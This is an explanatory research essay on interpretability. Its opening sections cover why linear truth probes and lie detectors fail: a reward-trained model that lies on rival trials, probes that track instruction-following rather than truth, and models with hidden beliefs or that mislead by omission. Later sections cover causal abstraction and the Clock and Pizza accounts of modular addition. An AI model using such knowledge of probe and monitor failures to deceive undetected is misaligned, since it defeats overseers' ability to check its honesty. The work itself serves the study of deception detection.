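The frozen probe succeeded partly by luck, because it was also trained only on ally trials and could have learned the required answer. Jayabahu did not test other starting instructions. Freezing can also produce a false negative. In a harder version of the game, the model must compare two quantities to work out the bit. When Jayabahu applied a frozen direction from the original game to the reward-trained Gemma model in this version, the probe's AUC fell to 0.282, although probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted probes makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the probe, because a frozen probe tests whether one particular direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether some direction works.

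### Is the direction really truth?

In the original game, the prompt states the bit, so a perfect probe could be reading a copy of the input. In the harder version, the model must infer the bit, which makes copying less likely as a general explanation. For Gemma-2-9B, probes could read the stated bit by layer 4, but their accuracy on the inferred bit stayed at chance until layer 16 and became perfect only later.

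A probe may be able to read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A probe tests only the first condition. When Jayabahu added the direction from the mixed probe to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The model may still use the bit, but this experiment gives no evidence that it does.

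Researchers could also mistake many other properties for truth. A probe may respond to whether a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify or written in the style of an encyclopedia. To rule out each property, researchers need true statements that lack it or false statements that have it, and they can label those statements only if they know which are true.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built several such tests. In one, the model must answer an arithmetic question in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so the true answer breaks the instruction and the false one follows it. Two probes trained on simple true and false statements, one of them adapted to conversations, had AUCs of 0.070 and 0.105 on Llama 3.3 70B. They seem to have followed obedience to the instruction far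 more than truth. Bürger is a co-author of this study, and the two probes use the same kind of balanced affirmative and negated training data that had worked in 2024.

von Klinski and colleagues then added questions to the training data for which the instructions demanded a false answer. The new probe scored 1.000 on this test and on two others. They note that this is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to remove these particular confusions. More impressively, it scored 0.976 at telling true from false answers when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther. But on another model, Gemma 4, an older probe also did almost perfectly on all three tests and then scored only 0.171 with the characters. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

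It is also unclear what standard of truth such a probe should use. When a model plays a flat-earther, "the Earth is flat" is false but agrees with the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. This is sensible for safety because a false answer can do harm whatever role produced it. However, they discarded every question on which the default belief was factually wrong, so belief and fact always agree in their data, and the results cannot show which of the two the probe follows. The difference matters for a lie detector, which must distinguish lies from false statements that the model believes.

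### What this means for monitors

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a model's answer differs from a probe's estimate of the truth. With the reward-trained Gemma model, a probe trained on ally trials would tend to output the required answer. On rival trials, that answer is the lie the model tells, so the two would usually match and the monitor would raise no alarm. Reversing the probe's output would help on rival trials but cause false alarms on ally trials. Training the probe on labelled examples of both honesty and deception would be better, but this is possible only after someone has caught the model deceiving.

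The opposite mistake is to treat a failed probe as evidence of concealment. Jayabahu cites earlier reports of AUCs around 0.37 after reinforcement learning or instructions to deceive. Aliasing could produce such scores, but the game does not show that it did in those cases. To support the claim that a model has lost or hidden the truth, researchers would at least need probes trained on examples that separate truth from the required answer.

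*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, after checking the models' written reasoning for those beliefs. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection favoured beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that many earlier test models had no verified hidden belief, which makes both positive and negative results on them hard to interpret, since a probe that finds no hidden belief in such a model may be correct.

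A truth probe without these faults would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models could reliably mislead without saying anything false. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise points out that a lie detector assesses only what a model asserts, so a model can conceal a great deal by omission.

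## What it means for two networks to perform the same computation

Whether two networks perform the same computation depends on what "the same" means, and a longer version of the earlier clock task helps distinguish the possible meanings. A network receives a starting hour $x$ and two waiting times, $y$ and $z$, each a whole number from 0 to 11. It must output the hour on a 12-hour clock after both waits, which is $x+y+z$ with 12 subtracted until the result is below 12.

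Two networks have the same input-output behaviour if they give the same answer for each of the 1,728 possible inputs. They run the same algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps, such as adding $x$ and $y$ first and $z$ afterwards. They have the same implementation if the activations and weights that carry out those steps also match, perhaps after renumbering the neurons. Networks with the same implementation always run the same algorithm, and networks that run the same algorithm always have the same behaviour, but neither implication holds in reverse. The neuroscientist David Marr drew similar distinctions in 1982.

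When people say that two networks compute differently, they usually mean that the networks use different algorithms. But a linear probe's score depends on the encoding, which is part of the implementation.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention fixes a variable at some value and lets the rules determine the rest. A network is also a causal model, with its neurons as the variables. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have counterparts in the network with matching effects.

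An alignment map specifies the counterparts. In the version that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use, it has three parts:

- For each layer, a reversible function $\phi$ rewrites the activation $h$ in new coordinates, $\phi(h)$.
- Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of these coordinates. No coordinate belongs to two variables, and some may belong to none.
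- For each variable, a function turns the values of its coordinates into a value of the variable.

Together, these parts translate the state of the whole network into values for all the algorithm's variables. Call this translation $\tau$. Let $N_i$ be the network $N$ under an intervention $i$, and let $\omega(i)$ be the matching intervention on the algorithm $H$. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if

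$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ in the permitted set. Researchers usually permit only interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it has in another run. In the network, this means computing $\phi(h)$ for both runs, copying the variable's coordinates from one to the other, undoing $\phi$ and letting the later layers continue.

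Two networks run the same algorithm $H$ if each has an alignment map that satisfies this equation. The two maps may be entirely different.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task on two pairs of objects, where the correct output is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes one variable for each pair, recording whether its objects match, and then compares the two variables. In a network they built by hand, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ for the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$. These values are equal only when $x_1=x_2$, so the first variable corresponds to whether the two neurons have equal values, and neither neuron determines it alone. In a network trained on a version of this task, a 2024 study led by Geiger found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two variables, but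 it found both variables after rotating the layer's coordinates.

### The clock in two encodings

Suppose networks A and B both solve the clock task by storing $m = x+y$ (on the clock) and $z$, and discarding $x$ and $y$. Network A stores $m$ as twelve switches with one turned on, and adds $z$ by moving the active position $z$ places along, wrapping from the last place to the first. Network B stores $m$ as a point on a circle at an angle of $150m$ degrees, and adds $z$ by rotating the point by $150z$ degrees. It then outputs the hour whose point is nearest the result. Twelve steps of 150 degrees make exactly five full turns, so the hours wrap around correctly, and each hour has its own point.

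Network C behaves identically but runs a different algorithm. It stores $y+z$ as twelve switches and then adds $x$. The table shows what happens when we run a network on inputs 9, 4 and 2 but replace its stored state with the one from a run on inputs 2, 6 and 5.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored quantity | $x+y$ | $x+y$ | $y+z$ |
| State in the first run | switch 1 on | point at 150° | switch 6 on |
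| State in the second run | switch 8 on | point at 120° | switch 11 on |
| Output of the first run | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output after the replacement | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| R² of a linear probe for $x+y$ | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.00 |

After the replacement, A moves its active switch from 8 to 10. B rotates its point by 300 degrees, from 120° to 60°, which is the point for 10. Their outputs also match for every other stored hour $m$ and every $z$, because both networks output $m+z$ on the clock. The alignment maps that establish this are simple. A's map gives the number of the active switch, and B's gives the hour its point represents. C uses the same kind of encoding as A, but no relabelling of its switches would make it output 10.

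The probe scores are for the case where all inputs are equally common. The 0.045 comes from the earlier formula for circles, with $n=12$ and $k=5$. A researcher who ranked the three networks by this probe would put B next to C and far from A, even though B runs the same algorithm as A and a different one from C.

Whether two networks perform the same computation also depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. An algorithm that goes from the inputs to the answer in a single step is an abstraction of all three networks. If we add variables for the sine and cosine of B's angle, the algorithm no longer matches A. "The same algorithm" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the algorithm. This matters for the Clock and Pizza algorithms, which researchers have attributed to networks trained on modular addition.

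### Can a rock tell the time?

The definition lets each network have its own map, and philosophers have long worried that such freedom makes implementation trivial. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that, on a naive account, any ordinary physical system implements any finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited set of states. For example, a rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If its state in the first second is labeled "hour 0", its state in the next "hour 1", and so on, the rock implements an hour counter. Other labels would give any other sequence. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

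David Chalmers replied that such labels describe only what happened to the rock. A system that implements a computation must also be one that would have behaved correctly under other conditions, such as a different starting state or input. Chalmers also required the system to have parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. The labels don't specify how the rock would have responded to a wait of five hours instead of two, and no part of the rock corresponds to the wait.

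Causal abstraction has both of Chalmers's safeguards, because it assigns separate coordinates to separate variables and tests what happens under interventions. These safeguards exclude the rock, but they are not enough for neural networks if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) meet the same difficulty in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* when they ask what logical knowledge a network contains. They write that every network represents all possible logical knowledge unless there is a principled restriction on the encoding.

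### A map from any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that an algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of a network, under interchange interventions and combinations of them, whenever five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable, meaning that some activation there makes it the clear winner.
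- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs an alignment map $\phi$ that computes the algorithm itself. Since the inputs are countable and every input has its own activation, one can choose $\phi$ so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, because the map can compute the variable's value from the input. After an interchange intervention, the coordinates come from different runs and form a combination that never occurs normally. The map can send this combination back to any activation, so one defines it to choose an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such activations, because each answer has uncountably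 many and there are only countably many combinations.

Network A violates the second assumption. It discards $x$ and $y$, so its middle layer does not determine $y+z$, and no map could align it with C's algorithm there. If A carried unused copies of $x$ and $y$, the construction would work. Discarding information can thus protect a network from trivial alignments, but transformers tend to preserve it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialized transformers satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. They concede that the third assumption can fail in language models, whose final layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to be the top prediction.

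If the assumptions hold and any map is allowed, every network that solves a task runs every algorithm that solves the task and fits inside the network. Having the same algorithm then means only having the same behaviour, so a researcher would learn nothing by comparing A and C.

### Perfect alignment with untrained models

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They compared linear maps, in which $\phi$ is essentially a rotation, with nonlinear ones, in which $\phi$ is a reversible neural network. They evaluated the maps by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

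One task used sentences in which one of two people gives the other something, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger two had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% on untrained, randomly initialized copies of all four. The untrained models had no procedure for the task, so the maps must have supplied it. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

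In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to use known algorithms. The formula "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" can be computed as written or as "Q and (P or R)". They trained a small network to use the first procedure, with its intermediate variables in fixed groups of neurons. On this network, a linear map scored perfectly for the first procedure and about 0.75 for the second. On a network trained to use the second procedure, the scores were perfect for the second and about 0.65 for the first. Nonlinear maps scored perfectly or nearly so for both procedures on both networks. This is good evidence that flexible maps can hide a real difference between algorithms, but weaker evidence that linear maps will find the right one in general, since the training had put the variables in a form that suits linear maps.

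Nonlinear maps did not always succeed. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that only copies the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The same kind of map could fit 1,000 training examples with more than 99% accuracy but not 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small for the complicated function the proof requires.

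### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion about implementation. If a map gives complete control over a network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they add that this may explain very little. Their example is a circuit that judges the first pair of objects, works out the final answer from all four objects in one step, and then copies that answer to the output. Under a suitable map, this circuit implements the algorithm that judges both pairs and compares the results, although most people would say that it never judges the second pair. Their position is coherent, but comparing networks still requires deciding which maps to count.

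The most common restriction is that $\phi$ must be linear. The function that reads a variable's value from its coordinates can still be nonlinear, so this restriction is weaker than requiring a linear probe to work. Network B meets it without any change of coordinates, since its circle lies in two coordinates of its own. Also requiring the hour to be a weighted sum of those coordinates would wrongly exclude B.

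Linear maps exclude some encodings that networks use. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences. These networks encode a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. If the same symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along one line, so no linear map can give each position its own coordinates. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model, but most researchers had searched with linear methods, which could have missed one.

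The restriction can also be too permissive. Suppose one coordinate, $u$, is +1 or −1 depending on some variable, but later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, $d$, affects the output but is always 0 in normal runs. A rotation can create a new coordinate along the direction $(1,1)$. Copying this coordinate's value from a run with $u=+1$ into a run with $u=-1$ changes $(u,d)$ from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. If the output changes because $d$ did, the ignored variable will appear to control it. Sutter and colleagues mention earlier work by Makelov and others on such illusions. *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise reports that rotations and other linear maps can use an added neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

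Another option is to require that a map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly high. This is the most encouraging result in their paper because, without assuming a linear encoding, the test distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. However, testing on new sentences is not enough if the names are familiar, because maps for untrained models generalized to those sentences too.

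Another reason Geiger and colleagues favour generalization is that people usually want an explanation in order to predict what a system will do next. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the same algorithm should handle pairs of arrows.

Requiring the map to generalize to unseen values would wrongly exclude some networks that encode each value separately. Suppose that A's twelve switches lie along unknown directions in a large activation, and that a researcher learns the map from runs with only ten of the hours. The researcher can't find the directions for the other two hours from those runs, so the map would probably fail on them, even though A handles all twelve the same way. B would pass easily, because ten points are more than enough to locate the plane of its circle. The test would then wrongly separate two networks that run the same algorithm.

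One could instead require an encoding that the network's own later layers can read. Geiger and colleagues suggest something like this when they ask for encodings native to how the system works. The requirement fits the clock networks well, because A's later layers move the switch and B's rotate the point. But it is hard to state precisely. In the proof by Sutter and colleagues, later layers produce the right answer from the activation that the map selects, so in a sense they can read that activation too.

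A stricter version would permit only interventions that produce activations like those in normal runs. This would rule out the proof, which relies on activations that never occur normally, and the illusion with $u$ and $d$. But it would also exclude many legitimate tests on transformers. A transformer's residual stream may still contain the original objects after the model has computed whether they match. Changing only the result of that computation can produce an activation that encodes "match" alongside two objects that differ, which no normal run would contain. Researchers need such conflicts to test whether the model relies on the result or on the objects.

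None of these restrictions is right for every network. The clock example is easy because A and B satisfy the definition with very simple maps, and both remain in normal states after every replacement. If two networks satisfy the definition only with a large nonlinear map, a researcher should at least check that the same kind of map fails on an untrained network.

### Several algorithms in one network

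Even with a strict limit on the maps, more than one algorithm may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR ("exactly one of the two inputs is 1"). There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms against groups of the original neurons, without changing coordinates. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 perfect alignments.

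They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment.

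Some of these multiple answers are harmless for comparing networks. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network that stored the hour twice would still run the algorithm of A and B. Two different algorithms in one network are a more serious problem. The tasks Méloux and colleagues used make this unusually likely, because with two binary inputs an explanation has only four cases to get right, apart from a little noise. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. No one knows whether it would fall to one in a large language model, and they argue that anyone who expects this should show why.

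They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If two algorithms both predict a network's behaviour and both let people control it, either may be good enough for practical purposes. But a network that fits more than one algorithm might share one with a second network and a different one with a third, while the second and third share only the trivial single-step algorithm. It is therefore safer to say that two networks share a particular algorithm, under a stated class of maps, than that they have the same one. Failing to find a shared algorithm is also weak evidence of a difference unless the researcher has tried the other algorithms that fit each network.

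## Modular addition: one algorithm described as two

In 2023, researchers reported that small networks trained on modular addition had learned two different algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. In this task, the network is given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $n-1$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. Most of the networks used $n=59$, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. In 2025, another group examined the same published networks and found that both kinds begin the calculation in the same way.

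Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had found that a one-layer transformer trained on this task places the numbers on circles, as other researchers later found in language models. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency $k$, and places the number $a$ at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/n$ on each. The later disagreement was about how a network computes the position of the sum from the positions of $a$ and $b$.

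### Adding angles or adding vectors

Nanda, Chan and colleagues concluded that their network adds the two angles, which is the Clock algorithm. The coordinates of the summed angle are

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

These formulas multiply a coordinate of $a$ by a coordinate of $b$. Attention can do this multiplication because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input.

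Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared this kind of transformer with one whose attention weights are constant. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings together, so the network needs another method. They proposed the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the vector sum

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\big).$$

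All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into thin slices. The direction of the line gives half the angle of the answer. The network can double this half-angle using absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

Each algorithm then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

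$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\big|\,\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza score is weak when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the vectors for 3 and 9 cancel out, and so do those for 2 and 8, even though 3 + 9 and 2 + 8 are different. No two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

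### Two metrics for telling them apart

Two metrics are based on the difference between the scores. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects a score in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. It is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, and equals 1 for any network that depends only on their sum. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. It is the average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The Pizza's extra factor depends only on $a-b$, so Pizza networks should have low distance irrelevance. The table compares the two example networks from the study.

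| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm attributed to it | Pizza | Clock |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained transformers with mixtures of constant and standard attention and saw a sharp transition from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as the share of standard attention rose. They said some networks might be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

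Their example of a Clock differed noticeably from an ideal one. In an exact Clock with one circle, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is $\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. Using more circles doesn't change the average. The network's value of 0.33 therefore suggests that it was doing something besides adding angles.

### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked inside the networks. They grouped the neurons of the first MLP layer by their main frequency and studied each group as a whole, using the neurons' inputs before ReLU. They modelled these inputs as

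$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a+\phi) + \cos(\theta_b+\psi),$$

where the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ can differ from neuron to neuron. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, expanding the cosines gives

$$N(a,b) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

Every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum. Over all pairs, these coordinates fill a disc. If the phases are independent, each neuron is instead a weighted sum of four numbers, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. These trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because the two angles vary separately. The paper proves that, under some conditions on how the phases are distributed, groups of such neurons have one of these two shapes with probability 1.

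The researchers downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and plotted one group of neurons from each. In both, two principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The points also formed a disc in a simpler network that adds the embeddings and passes the sum straight to an MLP. In a network that receives the two embeddings concatenated, the points formed a torus instead, and four components each explained about 25% of the variance.

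The evidence against a Clock is that the points fill a disc, with their distance from the centre depending on $a-b$. In an exact Clock, the points would lie on a circle. The 99% figure alone would not rule out a Clock, because an exact Clock also needs only two components, the cosine and sine of the summed angle.

To test whether the result was general, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and estimated each neuron's phases. They compared the phase distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy was about 0.02 to 0.03 between transformers with constant and standard attention, and about 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the networks with concatenated inputs. The two kinds of transformer were not identical, but much closer to each other than to the network that formed a torus.

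### The same mistake without a probe

Zhong and colleagues made the original error without training a probe. They assumed two forms that the calculation could take after attention, worked out how each would affect the network's outputs, and sorted networks by those effects. But the logic is the same as inferring from a failed probe that a variable is absent. A metric tests at once whether a network runs an algorithm and whether the algorithm affects the outputs as the researcher expects. Asymmetric gradients show that a network's scores depend on more than the plain sum of the two embeddings, but not that the network adds angles.

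The networks with concatenated inputs have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock should, but they have no attention and their first layer does not multiply anything. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two metrics mostly detect whether neurons have different phases for $a$ and $b$.

The output formulas can mislead in the other direction too. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, fitted both formulas to the scores of a network with constant attention, which should be a Pizza. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. They traced this to a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which adds a term proportional to

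$$-\cos(\theta_a-\theta_b)\,\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

This term helps most when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, where the Pizza score is weakest. If the term were half as large as the main term, the factor multiplying $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$ would vary only between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1. The output would then look much more like a Clock's, although the network would still start by adding vectors. Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction in their Pizza network but thought it contributed little. Their fits to single circles would have missed it, because keeping only one circle removes the circle at twice its frequency.

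Yip and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. A neuron whose input has phase $\phi$ contributes to the scores with a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. With the phases spread around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(\theta_c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

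In their main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. This close approximation explains how a network can get from the disc to the answer without using attention to multiply. They tested only networks with constant attention, so the result does not establish that standard networks finish the calculation the same way.

### Does the revision hold up?

The theorem about discs and tori cannot refute the Clock by itself, because it assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, which excludes the summed angle. The researchers also used this assumption to estimate the phases of the 703 networks of each type, so that comparison could not have detected angle addition either. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well the assumption fits real neurons. It fits most of them well, but some neurons in the standard-attention networks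 also contain a wave in $a+b$, which the Clock uses. The paper concludes that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", unless "Clock" means a network that only adds angles.

The choice between disc and torus is also less sharp than the theorem suggests. If a neuron's two phases differ by $\varepsilon$, the share of its variance outside the disc's plane is $\sin^2(\varepsilon/2)$. Even with 99% of the variance in the plane, the phases can differ by about 11 degrees. If the phases are independent, the share averages one half, which fits the four components of 25% each in the networks with concatenated inputs. Small phase differences could matter more than their variance suggests, because they add information about $\theta_a-\theta_b$ where the vector sum is short.

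Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the original metrics for their own networks. Neither metric always separated constant from standard attention, but the two kinds of network still differed on average. The discrepancy was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table. Zhong and colleagues had found a real difference in how the networks' outputs behave, and the revision mainly changes its explanation. The networks seem to differ in how far they depart from plain vector addition, rather than in which of two algorithms they run.

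The theorem describes the inputs to ReLU in the first layer, so two networks could start from the same disc and use it differently afterwards. One-layer transformers have less room to differ, because only one ReLU step and a linear map remain. In deeper networks, the researchers followed the shapes through later layers by counting holes (a disc has none and a circle has one). Both kinds of transformer moved from discs towards circles in nearly the same way. But the method is unreliable at detecting small holes, and in every case the researchers checked by hand, an output-score shape classified as a disc was a circle with a small hole. They compared the shapes but did not intervene on them. Under the previous section's definition of a shared algorithm, the more direct test would be to replace the disc coordinates at every frequency with those from another pair of numbers and check that the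 answer changes accordingly.

Would an ordinary linear probe have settled the original question? After attention, an exact Clock contains the answer's own point on the circle, so a linear probe with 59 labels could read it perfectly. On an exact disc, it would learn nothing, as in the sign-flip example, because the points for each answer average to the centre. A quadratic probe would succeed. If we treat the vector sum as a complex number, its square is

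$$\big(e^{i\theta_a}+e^{i\theta_b}\big)^2 = 4\cos^2\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\,e^{i(\theta_a+\theta_b)},$$

which points exactly at the answer. A linear probe could therefore distinguish the two ideal algorithms. On a real standard-attention network, however, it might succeed by using the small wave in $a+b$, even if the network relied mostly on the disc.

### A shared remainder algorithm

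In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. One could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

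A neuron can do part of this if its frequency divides $n$. With $n=66$ and a frequency of 11, $\cos(2\pi\cdot 11a/66)$ depends only on the remainder when $a$ is divided by 6. But 59 is prime, so no available frequency groups numbers by an exact remainder. Instead, a neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, because candidates that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

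They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Suppose the frequencies are chosen at random and each contributes $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$ to the score of $c$. For $n=59$, their bound implies that with five frequencies, the right answer has at least a 90% chance of beating every other by more than 0.5. Trained networks with learned embeddings typically use three to seven frequencies.

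The experiments support the account well. In MLPs with up to four layers, the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy under many training settings. For $n=66$, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact remainders, as expected if the networks were approximating the theorem. Transformers again needed waves in $a+b$, this time mainly in their later layers.

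However, the shared algorithm is a very general template: choose a few frequencies, use neurons to pick out groups of numbers that contain the answer, and combine the groups. The paper explicitly allows Clock and Pizza circuits as different ways of carrying it out. It therefore supports a shared algorithm at a coarse level but does not show whether the finer steps differ. It also does not independently support the paper on discs and tori, since the two share lead authors and the later one relies on the earlier one's neuron model.

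### Two accounts of composing permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that compose permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Applying one permutation after another gives a third, and there are 120 permutations of five items. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained one-layer networks to output the composition of two given permutations. They concluded that the networks use representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each permutation $g$ so that $\rho(g)\rho(h)=\rho(gh)$. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

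$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

which is highest when $c=ab$. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The algorithm generalizes the Clock, whose matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks learned it consistently.

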